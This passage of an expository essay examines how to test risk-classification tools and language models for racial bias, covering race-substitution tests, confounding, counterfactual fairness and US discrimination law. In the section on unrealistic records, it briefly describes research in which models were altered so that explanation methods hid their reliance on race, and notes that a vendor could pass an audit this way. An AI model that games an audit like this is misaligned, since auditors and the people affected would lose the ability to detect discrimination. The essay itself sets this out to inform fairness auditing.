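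Neither result alone shows whether the model uses race. Any race-blind model, including a logistic regression, can produce different average responses in the two groups because their records differ. And a model with no interaction can still use race directly. The tool at the start of this section gives everyone two points for the same input change, so race and the input change don't interact on the points scale. But the tool also adds a point for being Black, and 40 of every 100 people respond differently as a result. A researcher who tested only the interaction would miss this, so the coefficient on race needs checking too.

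### Changing the race field

A tester who can run the model can switch the race field in each record instead of searching for people whose records are otherwise equal. This race-substitution test only concerns what the model does with its inputs, so it does not require that anyone's race could really change in isolation.

In the worked example, changing the race field moves 20% of people to another category. These are the 12 in every 100 people who have 3 race-neutral points and the 8 who have 6. White people move to a higher category when their race is changed to Black, and Black people move to a lower one when theirs is changed to White. The test therefore detects the model's use of race, which transition rates, reweighting and the decomposition all failed to detect.

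The tester can also combine race substitution with the input change by running each record four times, with each race before and after the change. This shows whether a person's response depends on the race field, as it does for 40% of people in the example. It also provides m_White for Black people's records and m_Black for White people's, so the tester can calculate both versions of the decomposition without any matches. For a trained model, however, some substituted records may be unlike anything in the training data. The output for such a record is still what the model would produce, but it may be rather arbitrary.

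A race-blind model always passes this test, however strong its proxies are. Suppose all the Black people in the example, and none of the White people, come from one district, and the tool now adds its extra point for that district and does not receive race. Everyone gets the same security level as before, with 23% of Black people and 15% of White people in high security. But changing the race field now changes nobody's level, so the test result falls from 20% to zero. Matching people on all the inputs would not help either, because no White person comes from that district.

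### Tests in courts and hospitals

In *From Arraignment to Resolution*, Rosen and Culotta (2026) applied race substitution to a model of criminal court cases. They trained it on 2,533 cases from a mid-sized US city to predict which of 20 outcomes, such as bond being set or a guilty plea, would occur at the next hearing. They then changed one feature at a time and recorded how far the predicted probabilities shifted. The average shift was 0.0009 for race, 0.0017 for age and 0.0032 for the number of prior cases. When the race field was set to "Black", the model was slightly more likely to predict that the court would appoint a public defender and find probable cause.

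A shift of 0.0009 is less than a tenth of a percentage point, but this is an average, and the effect on a few people could be larger. The average would be the same if 1% of predictions shifted by nine percentage points and the rest did not change. By comparison, the number of prior cases, which one would expect to matter a great deal, shifted the predictions by only a third of a percentage point. The model relied mainly on the clerks' written notes. Changing the race field did not change these notes or remove any information about race that they contained.

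Rosen and Culotta acknowledge that their result "does not establish that performance is equitable across demographic groups", because they did not compare the model's error rates by race. A model can respond very little to the race field and still make more mistakes about one group than another.

A model can miss more cases in one racial group than in another even when changing patients' recorded race leaves its overall miss rate the same. Wang, Sambamoorthi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times*, trained a model on 173,856 emergency department visits to predict which patients would wait at least 30 minutes. The model missed 24% of the White patients who waited that long and 15% of the Hispanic patients who did. When the researchers changed "Hispanic" to "White" in the records and kept everything else the same, the overall miss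 rate stayed at 21%. They suggest that the difference between the groups may arise partly because long waits were more common among Hispanic patients (54% of visits) than White patients (44%). However, they report only overall accuracy after the switch, so changes in opposite directions could have offset one another.

### Audits of language models

Language models often receive no race field, so researchers state a person's race in the text or signal it with a name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models to decide whether job applicants should get a phone interview. They used 6,006 real US job postings and created 24,024 pairs of applicants. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or distinctively White.

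GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Gao and colleagues see a reversal between generations of models, but only one of the 14 models dates from before 2024, so they have little evidence about the older generation.

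Their counts also show that a net gap can leave out many changed decisions. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The name changed the decision in 5.8% of pairs, more than twice the net gap. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, the decision differed in 15.2% of pairs, while the net gap was 3 points. Some of these differences may not be due to race, because two White names might also get different decisions. Testing pairs of White names as well would show how many are due to the particular names.

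The choice of baseline matters too. In the study of police narratives described earlier, *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, few effects of stated race or sex remained significant after correction, and the largest was 5.4 percentage points. In one version of the test, a model was 2.07 to 3.44 points less likely to label someone as possibly homeless for every named race than when the narrative gave the person's race as "unknown". The named races differed from one another by less than 1.4 points, so most of the effect came from naming any race at all. An audit that compared only "Black" with "unknown" would have wrongly suggested that the effect was specific to Black people.

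Randomness in the answers also complicates the test. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, call the rate at which a model changes its answer to the same prompt the "noise floor". They cite a clinical system that chose a different action in 8.7% of repeated runs. If changing a patient's race altered 9% of that system's answers, that would be almost no evidence that race mattered.

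They measured this noise in their own audit, which covered 17 models in 24 configurations. The models read descriptions of patients in pain, rated the pain and decided whether to give opioids. The researchers varied the patient's race and sex, either stating them or signalling them with a name, and compared each version with one in which the patient was a White man. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. Nearly half used only six cases, too few for any to have survived correction. The rest used 50 cases written by a clinician and are much more informative.

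This null result is stronger for pain ratings than for opioid decisions. Young and Matthews could rule out average differences of more than one point on the ten-point pain scale, but for opioid decisions, the first of their two studies could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Stating race and signalling it with a name are also only two of the ways a model might pick it up. Earlier research that Young and Matthews cite found that language models make racist decisions from dialect alone, and that the prose of a résumé can reveal demographic identity even after identifying details are removed.

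## How do features correlated with race affect the reading?

Many inputs to a prison classification tool are correlated with race and with one another. A tester can still measure how the tool responds to a single input, but these correlations make it much harder to say why the response differs between Black and White prisoners, or what would happen to a real person whose circumstances changed.

### Where confounding enters

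Carey and Wu define a confounder as a variable that affects both the input and the outcome, which can make it look as if one causes the other. Suppose a tool gives two points for each disciplinary report and three points for being under 25, and young prisoners get more reports. Prisoners with three reports will score more than two points higher, on average, than prisoners with two, because a larger share of them are young. Age therefore confounds the comparison. If a tester instead adds one report to every record, whatever the prisoner's age, every score goes up by exactly two points, so age doesn't confound the result.

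Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, express this as a condition on the inputs that the tester leaves alone:

P(other inputs | tester sets one input) = P(other inputs)

Selecting people who already have a given value of a feature does not isolate that feature's effect, because their other inputs tend to differ too. Taufiq and colleagues show that explanation methods based on this kind of selection can rate two correlated features as about equally important even if the model uses only one of them.

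Confounding is again a problem when someone attributes the transition gap to race, because the tester didn't assign anyone's race. If the Black prisoners in the file are younger than the White prisoners, some of the gap may come from age. Confounding also matters when someone reads the model's response as a forecast. An extra report may raise a prisoner's predicted risk of violence partly because gang members, whom the file doesn't identify, get more reports, but writing up a prisoner for something trivial wouldn't make the prisoner more violent.

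### One feature in a causal diagram

A causal diagram joins variables with arrows that run from causes to effects. A simple one for prior arrests has two lines:

race → exposure to policing → recorded arrests → score

offending → recorded arrests

Exposure to policing and recorded arrests are mediators, which means that they carry the effect of race to the score.

Suppose police make an arrest for half of offences in heavily patrolled districts and a quarter elsewhere. For simplicity, assume that everyone's record matches these rates exactly, and that all the Black people live in heavily patrolled districts and all the White people elsewhere. The tool gives two points per arrest and ignores race. After eight offences, a Black person has four arrests and eight points, while a White person has two arrests and four points.

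Holding arrests fixed removes this difference, because anyone with two arrests gets four points. This comparison tests whether the tool treats equal records equally, but it can't establish whether being Black leads to a higher score, because it excludes the effect of policing that reaches the score through arrests. It also compares people who have behaved differently, since with two arrests each, the Black person has committed four offences and the White person eight.

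In *Counterfactual fairness: The case study of a food delivery platform's reputational-ranking algorithm*, Piccininni (2022) analyses a case in which a court in Bologna faced a similar choice. A food delivery company ranked its riders partly on whether they turned up for shifts they had booked. On Mondays the top group could start booking shifts at 11:00, the middle group at 15:00 and the bottom group at 17:00. One rider testified that the top group could book up to 40 hours and the bottom group only one or two.

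Unions complained that riders who went on strike fell in the ranking. The company replied that its algorithm did not take account of the reasons for an absence. In December 2020 the court ruled against the company. Strikers miss shifts because they are on strike, so comparing them with other riders who missed shifts removes the effect the unions were complaining about. The company already adjusted the scores of riders who had an accident at work or whose app failed, so it had chosen to ignore other reasons.

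In other cases it makes sense to hold a mediator fixed. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) discusses admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, when men's admission rate was 14 percentage points higher than women's. Women tended to apply for more competitive courses. Kusner and colleagues regard the resulting difference as acceptable if the choice of course was under the applicant's control.

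Arrests fall between these cases. They depend partly on what a person did, which a prison may reasonably consider, and partly on how closely the police were watching. An audit that holds arrests fixed treats the whole arrest record as a result of what the person did.

### Controlling for too little or too much

Analysts who can't run a tool often use a regression to compare Black and White people who are similar in other ways. The result depends on which features the regression includes.

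Suppose a prison sends everyone who has escaped before to high security, and past escapes predict future ones well. If 30% of Black prisoners and 20% of White prisoners have escaped before, a regression that leaves out past escapes may, because of omitted-variable bias, show a racial difference of ten percentage points that the prison could easily justify.

Controlling for too many variables can hide a disparity. Suppose another prison sends everyone who was unemployed before their sentence to high security. That is 60% of Black prisoners and 40% of White prisoners, and unemployment has no connection with behaviour in custody. A regression that controls for unemployment will find no racial difference, which correctly suggests that the prison isn't using race. But a useless criterion has still put 20 more of every 100 Black prisoners in high security than of every 100 White prisoners, and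 a claim of disparate impact depends on that difference. Understating it by controlling for such a criterion is called included-variable bias.

One remedy is to control only for risk. The analyst uses all the available features to estimate how likely each prisoner is to escape or become violent, and compares the security levels of Black and White prisoners with the same estimated risk. In the first prison the racial difference disappears, because prisoners who have escaped before are riskier. In the second, where unemployment doesn't affect risk, the 20-point difference remains. Some causes of risk will be missing from the file, so the analyst should calculate how strong a missing factor would have to be to account for the result.

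This remedy depends on an unbiased measure of risk. If the file records violence only when an officer writes it up, and officers write up Black prisoners more readily, the risk estimates for Black prisoners will be too high. Black prisoners will then have a lower actual risk than White prisoners with the same estimated risk, so the comparison will understate the burden on Black prisoners.

Choosing whose records to study is also a form of control. Carey and Wu warn against conditioning on a collider, a variable that two others both influence, because this can create a correlation between two unrelated things. Imprisonment can be a collider. In the policing example, suppose courts imprison everyone with at least two arrests. Black people reach two arrests after four offences and White people after eight. Even if the two groups offend equally often overall, the Black people in prison will have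 committed fewer offences on average than the White people there.

### Equal arrests and equal offending

*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much difference it makes to compare people with equal offending instead of equal arrests, for four risk scores that courts and other agencies use. None of the four uses race as an input.

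The researchers randomly sampled 10,000 people from Harris County, Texas, arrest records from 1992 to 2012 and calculated each person's scores. They first compared Black and White people of the same sex and similar age who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence. The Black people's scores were only slightly higher.

They then estimated how many offences had not led to an arrest. For drug offences and drunk driving they used a national survey that asks people what they have done and whether police arrested them. For property and violent offences they used a national survey of victims. For each type of offence and each combination of age, sex and race, the calculation was:

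offences = arrests ÷ arrest rate

For example, if a group has 100 arrests for an offence and 5% of such offences lead to arrest, its members have committed about 2,000, and 1,900 are missing from the records. The researchers distributed the missing offences at random within each group, giving more to people with more arrests of that type. They then compared Black and White people again, this time matching them on total offences, recorded and simulated.

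| Risk score | Black-White difference, matched on arrests | Black-White difference, matched on all offences |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, new arrest | 1.11 | 7.12 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.88 | 4.65 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale, version 3 | 0.54 | 4.47 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 2.76 | 10.72 |

The differences are percentages of each score's range. On the Virginia score, which runs from 0 to 5 in this sample, the average difference rises from about 0.14 points to 0.54. An average difference of half a point could move quite a few people across a threshold.

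The direction of this result is not very surprising, because all four scores count arrests or convictions, and the surveys suggest that arrests follow a larger share of Black men's drug and drunk-driving offences than of White men's. The study adds an estimate of the size of the effect, which depends on the accuracy of the arrest rates used. The researchers had to apply national rates to a single county, and people don't always report their offences honestly. The figures in the table also assume that people with an arrest record committed all the offences estimated for their group. When the researchers instead used data to estimate the share these people committed, the differences were slightly smaller. The differences also persisted under all the other settings they tried.

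For Hispanic people, matching on all offences made little difference. After this matching, the gap with non-Hispanic White people was less than 1% of the range on every score. But the victim survey included too few Hispanic people to estimate their arrest rates reliably, so the researchers used White people's rates for property and violent offences, which may have hidden an effect.

The study is also relevant to what an input change represents. Suppose adding one arrest to every record moves 40% of each racial group up a level, so the transition gap is zero. At the arrest rates in the earlier example, one more offence leads to an arrest half the time for a Black person and a quarter of the time for a White person. One more offence would therefore move 20% of Black people and 10% of White people up a level, a gap of ten percentage points, even though the gap per added arrest is zero.

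Disciplinary reports have the same weakness, because an officer has to notice something and decide to write it up. *Analysis of the Pennsylvania Additive Classification Tool* gives reason to suspect racial bias in that process. The surveys leave out people in prison, so to measure this bias an auditor would need a record of misconduct that doesn't depend on officers' reports. Without one, a test that adds a report to every file can't show whether the same misbehaviour has the same consequences across races.

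### Records that nobody has

Changing one input while its correlates stay the same can produce a record that matches no real person. In an example from De Lara and colleagues, changing only the recorded sex of a typical man may produce a woman who is 190 cm tall and weighs 85 kg.

A points table can handle such a record because it assigns points to any combination of features. A trained model's output, however, may be rather arbitrary for a record unlike its training data. Taufiq and colleagues describe research in which models relied entirely on sensitive features, such as race, when classifying real people. The researchers altered the models' behavior on unrealistic records so that a common type of explanation method attributed nothing to those features. A vendor could probably pass a race-stratified test the same way.

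Unrealistic records distort the comparison between racial groups most when they are more common in one group. Suppose a tester adds two earlier prison terms to every record, and nobody under 22 in the training data has more than one. Every changed record for a prisoner under 22 is unlike anything in the training data. These prisoners make up 25% of the Black group and 10% of the White group. Among older prisoners, the model moves 20% of each group up a level.

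| What the model does with the unrealistic records | Black transition rate | White transition rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves 80% of them up | 35% | 26% | 9 |
| Moves 20% of them up | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Moves none of them up | 15% | 18% | −3 |

Three models that behaved in these three ways could be equally accurate on real prisoners.

A tester can make the altered records more realistic by changing several features together. For example, a tester who adds two prison terms might also raise the age of anyone under 22. But then the tester can't tell whether the prison terms or the age caused the model's response. More of the Black prisoners are under 22, so the age change would also alter the Black group's records more than the White group's.

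Another option is to set a plausibility limit and exclude any changed record that falls outside it. Taufiq and colleagues restrict their method to realistic records, which they can identify by training a second model to tell real records from altered ones. In the example, the gap is then zero. But the limit excludes a quarter of the Black prisoners and a tenth of the White prisoners, so the result describes only people aged 22 and over. The tester should report how many people of each race the limit excludes.

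The tester could also sample from the observed distribution by finding, for each prisoner, real people who have the new number of prison terms and copying their other features too. Every record is then realistic, but the confounding described at the start of this section comes back. People with more prison terms are older, so a model that uses only age would seem to respond to prison terms. And if the tester copies only from people of the same race, the other features may change by different amounts in the two groups.

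The best choice depends on the purpose of the test. For example, a test concerned with clerical errors should include unrealistic records, because careless data entry produces them.

### Counterfactual fairness

The tests so far start from people's actual records and change an input. Counterfactual fairness, the standard that Kusner and colleagues proposed, starts from what a person's record would have been if their race had been different. A model is counterfactually fair if, for every record x, race a, other race a′ and category y:

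P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here A is race, X is the rest of the record, Ŷ is the category the model assigns, and U is the background factors that race doesn't cause. The left side is the probability that the model puts this person in category y. The right side is the probability that it would have done so if the person had been of race a′, with the same background factors but with every feature that depends on race changed to match.

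This standard can give the opposite answer to a race-substitution test. Suppose heavier policing adds exactly one arrest to every Black person's record, so that:

arrests = U + A, where A is 1 for Black people and 0 for White people

A race-blind tool that gives two points per arrest passes the race-substitution test. But it isn't counterfactually fair, because a Black person with three arrests gets six points and would have had two arrests, and so four points, if they were White. A second tool subtracts one arrest from every Black person's total before scoring it. This tool is counterfactually fair, because the same person gets four points and would also have got four if they were White. But it fails the race-substitution test, because changing their recorded race to White while keeping all three arrests raises the score from four to six.

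Kusner and colleagues prove a similar result with an example about car insurance. People of one race are more likely to drive red cars but no more likely to drive aggressively, and aggressive drivers also prefer red cars. An insurer that predicts accidents from car colour alone will overcharge people of that race. In a linear model, adding race as an input corrects this by letting the model cancel out the part of car colour that is due to race.

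Some measures with similar names work differently. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, describes an "Unfairness Score", the share of people whose predicted label would change if their demographic information changed and all other factors stayed fixed. If those fixed factors include arrests, this is a race-substitution test, and every race-blind tool will get a perfect score of zero.

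Building a counterfactually fair model requires assumptions, which Kusner and colleagues sort into three levels. At the weakest level, the model uses only features that race doesn't affect, but there may be few or none. The next level requires assuming that a hidden factor, such as a student's knowledge, influences the recorded features and is independent of race. The strongest level requires assuming exact equations, which are used to separate what race explains in a person's record from what is specific to that person.

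They tried the second and third levels on data from 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades. A model that used every feature, including race and sex, had a typical error of 0.873. Leaving out race and sex raised the error to 0.894. The error was 0.929 for the model based on a hidden factor and 0.918 for the one based on exact equations. The loss of accuracy is modest, but the fairness of both models depends on whether the assumed causes are right.

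### Separating the paths

Counterfactual fairness counts every effect of race on the record as unfair. Someone who objects to biased policing may not object to every other way race could affect a score. Carey and Wu explain that a path-specific effect measures the effect of changing race along some paths while leaving the others as they were. Suppose being Black adds two points to a person's score through policing and one through employment. The total effect is three points, but the effect through policing alone is two. To calculate the policing effect, the analyst changes the person's arrests to what they would have been had the person not been Black, and leaves employment as it is.

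Plečko and Bareinboim develop a more general split of the difference between two groups into direct, indirect and spurious parts. It can also apply to a transition gap. Let y mean that the input change moves a person to another category. Then:

direct = P(y if Black but with the same record | White) − P(y | White)

indirect = P(y if Black | White) − P(y if Black but with the same record | White)

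spurious = P(y | Black) − P(y if Black | White)

The three parts add up to the transition gap. Suppose 20% of White prisoners and 30% of Black prisoners change category. If the tool received "Black" as the White prisoners' race and nothing else changed, 22% of them would change category. If their records also changed to what they would have been had they been Black, 28% would. The ten-point gap then consists of two direct points, six indirect and two spurious.

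The spurious part comes from differences, such as age, that are correlated with race but not caused by it. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) estimated a version of it at 2.6 percentage points in the COMPAS data. Age accounted for about 85% of this and sex for the rest.

In a race-blind tool, the direct part of the gap is zero, so the whole gap is a composition difference. The gap is indirect if it is caused by heavier policing of Black people, and spurious if it arises because the Black prisoners happen to be younger. The transition rates may be identical in the two cases. According to Plečko and Bareinboim, statistical measures alone can't tell such mechanisms apart, even with unlimited data.

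A gap of zero is no more informative, because an indirect part of six points and a spurious part of minus six would cancel. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that training a model to eliminate the overall difference between groups is almost never enough to control the separate parts. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) therefore requires each part to be zero unless it reflects a "business necessity".

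These splits need fewer assumptions than full counterfactual fairness, but the analyst still has to decide which features race affects and which are only correlated with it, and has to assume that no important common cause is missing. A diagram that leaves out one of the tool's inputs can make a race-blind tool seem to use race, just as a rebuilt model can. *Fair Enough?* (2023) adds that the more finely an analyst divides an effect, the more likely it is that observational data can't determine the answer without further assumptions.

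### What rerunning the model can't settle

Rerunning a model shows how its outputs depend on its inputs. Causal measures also depend on how people came to have those inputs, and different histories can produce identical records.

Suppose half of Black people and half of White people have one arrest, and everyone else has three. If each person would have had the same number of arrests whatever their race, a tool that counts arrests is counterfactually fair to everyone. If instead everyone with one arrest would have had three if they were of the other race, and everyone with three would have had one, the tool is counterfactually fair to no one. The records are the same in both cases. Even an impossible experiment that assigned race at random couldn't distinguish them, because half of each group would still have one arrest and half would have three.

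Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that assumptions of this kind are "in general unfalsifiable", and they recommend treating causal models as provisional.

The problem is central to a dispute about whether counterfactual fairness adds anything to demographic parity, a much simpler standard that requires a model to assign each category to the same share of every group. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two are essentially equivalent. They prove that a counterfactually fair model satisfies demographic parity if the background factors are independent of race. For the converse, they take any model that satisfies demographic parity and treat its prediction as the person's hidden background factor. A new model that outputs this factor is counterfactually fair, because changing the person's race doesn't change the factor.

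They also tested simple methods of achieving demographic parity, including this adjustment:

adjusted score = overall mean + overall standard deviation × (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

On several datasets, two such methods were fairer, more accurate and faster than three existing methods for counterfactual fairness.

Silva (2024), who helped create the original standard, disagrees in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* and gives a counterexample that uses almost the same adjustment. If scores in each group follow a normal distribution, adjusting them makes the two distributions identical, so the result satisfies demographic parity. But a person's adjusted score might still change if their race were different. That depends on the correlation between the scores people would have as Black people and the scores they would have as White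 people. No one has both scores, so researchers can't estimate this correlation from the data. Unless the correlation is perfect, the adjusted score is generally not counterfactually fair.

Silva has the better argument. Rosenblatt and Witter say that their result applies when the analyst is free to choose the causal model, but that freedom makes the result much weaker. The result proves only that the tool is fair under some causal model. In the arrests example, the tool is fair under one model and unfair to everyone under another.

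The claim that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity holds up better, but only in simple cases. Silva notes that it can fail if a model uses features that are associated with race but not caused by it. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that it holds for the Berkeley example if there is no confounding. Someone who accepts that condition could treat unequal admission rates as proof that the university was not counterfactually fair. But they would reach the same conclusion even if every department treated men and women alike and women applied to more competitive ones. This result is of little help in interpreting a transition gap, because demographic parity concerns the share of people in each category, not the share who move between them.

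An analyst can work out the range of answers that the data allow instead of choosing one causal model. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) presents a method that finds the causal diagrams compatible with the data and discards any that conflict with expert knowledge. For each remaining diagram, the method simulates many sets of hidden factors and causal rules that could have produced the records, calculates the fairness measure for each set, and reports an interval. When Rho and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, they found that changing race to African-American had a positive effect on the score, and they classify this effect as spurious.

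The method still depends on the experts' judgement about which diagrams to discard. More records make the interval more reliable but don't necessarily shrink it to a single number, because several causal diagrams may fit the data equally well. If the interval for the effect of policing on a transition gap ran from −2 to 8 percentage points, the analyst could rule out an effect of 15 points but not an effect of zero.

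## When would a difference count as discrimination?

Even if an analyst knew exactly how much policing, age and the tool's own use of race each contributed to a transition gap, someone would still have to decide which of those parts, if any, count as discrimination. Scholars disagree about this, partly because they disagree about what race is. The law also varies by country, and a gap that would probably fail as evidence in a US court might help a plaintiff in Canada.

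### Discrimination as an effect of perceived race

Statisticians' rule of "no causation without manipulation" makes it hard to treat race as a cause, because a researcher can change a prisoner's record but not the prisoner's race. In 2011 Greiner and Rubin suggested instead studying the race that a decision-maker perceives. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) builds on that idea. In its main example, a prosecutor reads a police report and decides whether to charge the arrested person. A researcher could change "white" to "Black" in the report and see whether the decision changes.

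Let M be 1 for people whom the police arrested. Let Y(b) be 1 if the prosecutor would charge a person after perceiving them as Black, and 0 otherwise, and let Y(w) be the same for White. Discrimination by the prosecutor is then the average difference among arrested people:

E[Y(b) − Y(w) | M = 1]

The police may have discriminated when they chose whom to arrest, and other researchers had warned that this could spoil any study based on arrest records. Gaebler and colleagues reply that although the officer perceives the person's race before writing the report, the prosecutor perceives it afterwards. Comparing people with similar reports therefore doesn't remove any of the prosecutor's own discrimination.

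Without an experiment, the comparison needs a condition called subset ignorability. Among arrested people with the same recorded features, the race the prosecutor perceives must be unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide the case if they perceived the person as being of either race. The condition fails if prosecutors also read witness statements that the researcher doesn't have, and those statements are more common in White people's cases.

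The same reasoning applies in a prison. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White prisoners break the same minor rule, and officers write up 40 of the Black prisoners and 20 of the White prisoners. A hearing officer who ignores race upholds half of the reports in each group, and a race-blind tool adds two points for each upheld report. As a result, 20 Black prisoners and 10 White prisoners each gain two points. By this definition, the officers who wrote the reports discriminated, but the hearing officer and the tool did not.

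The best argument for the definition is that it lets us assign responsibility. Prison officials who knew only that Black prisoners had more points would not know what to fix. Researchers can also measure the effect by experiment. Gaebler and colleagues cite a field trial that masked people's race in the police narratives prosecutors used for real charging decisions.

For a race-blind tool, the definition gives an effect of zero however large the transition gap is. The definition is more useful for staff overrides, because staff usually know a prisoner's race. Researchers could compare overrides among prisoners with the same score and file, but the comparison could be skewed by anything staff knew that was not in the file, such as rumours about gangs.

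### The objection that race cannot be isolated

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann rejected this approach in a 2019 article, concluding that race "cannot be conceptualized as an isolated treatment" in a causal model (quoted in Leavitt, 2026, *Which Effect of Race?*).

On this view, part of being Black in the United States is being more likely to live in a heavily policed area and, as a result, to have a longer record. This makes being Black different from a trait like height, which a person could have in any society. An experiment that changes only the word "Black" and holds policing and record equal leaves out much of what the word refers to.

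Leavitt discusses an example from Hu and Kohler-Hausmann about two people arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighbourhood in Brooklyn. Their files are identical except for race. A Black arrestee is "expected" there and a White one "unexpected", so the prosecutor may interpret even the shared location differently in each case.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann made a related argument about sex and machine learning in 2020. Causal diagrams treat sex as a separate trait that produces other features, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think many of those features help make up the category. Kasirzadeh and Smart, in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, also doubt that social categories can be changed as if they were separate traits. If they are right, the question of how a tool would have scored a person had they been of another race may have no clear answer.

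Race-stratified and race-substitution tests are still valid measurements of software. The objection applies to inferring "the tool does not discriminate" from "the race field has no effect". On this view, a race-blind tool that adds points for living in Brownsville is responding to part of what race is.

Many inputs to a prison tool are more common in one racial group than another, but it would be odd to call all of them discriminatory. A prison has a good reason to count escapes even if one group has more of them. Some of these critics hold that nobody can identify an effect of race without also making a moral judgement. That seems right for a charge of discrimination, but it means a transition gap can't settle the matter for them either. They would want to know whether it is fair to raise someone's security level because of their record, given how Black and White prisoners come to have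 such records.

### Race as a bundle of sticks

Sen and Wasow (2016) take a middle position, describing race as a "bundle of sticks" that includes skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood. A researcher cannot replace the whole bundle in an experiment, but can change one element and measure the response.

Many input changes are of this kind. The earlier race-blind tool added a point for living in an all-Black district. Changing the race field moved nobody to another level, but changing the district would move 20% of people. Sen and Wasow's approach would treat that movement as the effect of one part of race.

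A transition gap is harder to describe in these terms. If a tester adds a disciplinary report to every record, the same stick changes for everyone. The gap arises because the other sticks differ, or because the tool uses race directly. The gap doesn't measure how the added stick affects one race as opposed to another.

### Two effects of race

Leavitt argues that both camps wrongly assume that an effect of race requires everything else to be held equal. On that assumption, Sen and Wasow study one cue at a time, and Kohler-Hausmann concludes that race has no such effect. Leavitt instead compares a decision-maker's responses to two people of different races whose other traits may also differ.

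This gives a family of effects. The all-else-equal effect compares the races as if both had the same mix of other traits. The within-race effect compares them using the mix each race has in society. Other effects fall between these two, holding some traits equal and letting others vary.

The choice can change what a study is about. In France, public debate about discrimination against Muslims mostly concerns people of North African origin. One hiring experiment isolated religion by comparing a Muslim and a Christian applicant who were both of Senegalese origin, but neither applicant is typical of the groups in the debate. The choice can also change the result. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates and found a positive within-race effect but an all-else-equal effect indistinguishable from zero.

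Leavitt writes about human decision-makers, but the definitions also work for a classification model. As before, m shows whether the input change moves a person with record x, and p is the share of a group with that record. Let w(x) be a set of weights that is the same for both races. Then:

all-else-equal effect = Σₓ w(x) × [m_Black(x) − m_White(x)]

within-race effect = Σₓ p_Black(x) × m_Black(x) − Σₓ p_White(x) × m_White(x)

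The within-race effect is the transition gap. In the earlier example of a race-blind tool with transition rates of 55% and 45%, it is ten percentage points, while the all-else-equal effect is zero. If the weights are the Black group's shares, the difference between the two effects equals the composition part of the gap. For a race-blind tool, the philosophical dispute is about whether that part can count as an effect of race.

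Leavitt makes a good case that the within-race difference can be called an effect, but that effect isn't necessarily discrimination. It includes a gap that arises because the Black prisoners in the file are younger, as well as one that arises because officers write them up more readily. An analyst who thinks the age difference is irrelevant can hold age equal and let reports vary, but has to defend that choice on moral or legal grounds. Leavitt leaves open how theories of discrimination should guide the choice.

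Both effects can still miss differences that cancel out. In the earlier example, the groups had identical records and the tool added one point for being Black. Both effects on transitions are zero there if the weights match the groups' shared distribution. The effects on the original share of people in high security are both eight percentage points.

### US law when race is an input

US courts treat a rule that classifies people by race differently from a neutral rule that burdens one race more than others. A government that uses a racial classification must pass strict scrutiny by showing that the classification is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Someone who challenges a neutral rule under the Constitution generally has to prove that officials intended to discriminate.

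*Johnson v. California* (2005) established that strict scrutiny applies inside prisons. To prevent gang violence, California had been separating new arrivals by race for up to 60 days when it assigned cellmates. The state argued that its policy was neutral because it segregated every race equally. The Supreme Court rejected that argument and sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny.

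A prison tool that added points for being Black would therefore face strict scrutiny even if its transition gap were zero. The plaintiff would not need a race-stratified test, only the formula, or a race-substitution test if the formula were too complex to read.

The same scrutiny would probably apply to a tool that used race to help Black prisoners, such as the one in the previous section that subtracted an arrest from every Black person's total. A prison that adopted it would need much better evidence than an assumed equation to justify the adjustment.

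Plaintiffs may struggle to see the formula. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes *Flores v. Stanford*, a 2021 case in which the owners of COMPAS imposed strict confidentiality conditions on an expert witness. Nguyen and colleagues note that experts may be able to examine such tools only during a trial and only if a judge orders it.

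### US law when equal records get different results

The Supreme Court has long said that equal protection requires governments to treat "similarly situated" people alike. Nguyen and colleagues trace this language to a 1920 tax case and also find it in *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), which concerned claims that prosecutors had selected defendants by race. To show a discriminatory effect, a defendant making this claim must identify similarly situated people of another race whom the government did not prosecute.

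If the real tool gave different security levels to a Black and a White prisoner who matched on every input, that would fit this idea well and be strong evidence of disparate treatment. The Pennsylvania regression is much weaker evidence, because prisoners who looked similarly situated in the researchers' data may have differed on inputs missing from it.

Nguyen and colleagues connect the legal language to individual fairness, a technical standard under which the more alike two people's circumstances are, the less their results may differ. A threshold can violate this standard without involving race. A prisoner with 9 points goes to low security and one with 10 goes to medium, though the two may be nearly identical. Whether that violates the standard depends on how much difference one point is supposed to represent, which the test cannot determine.

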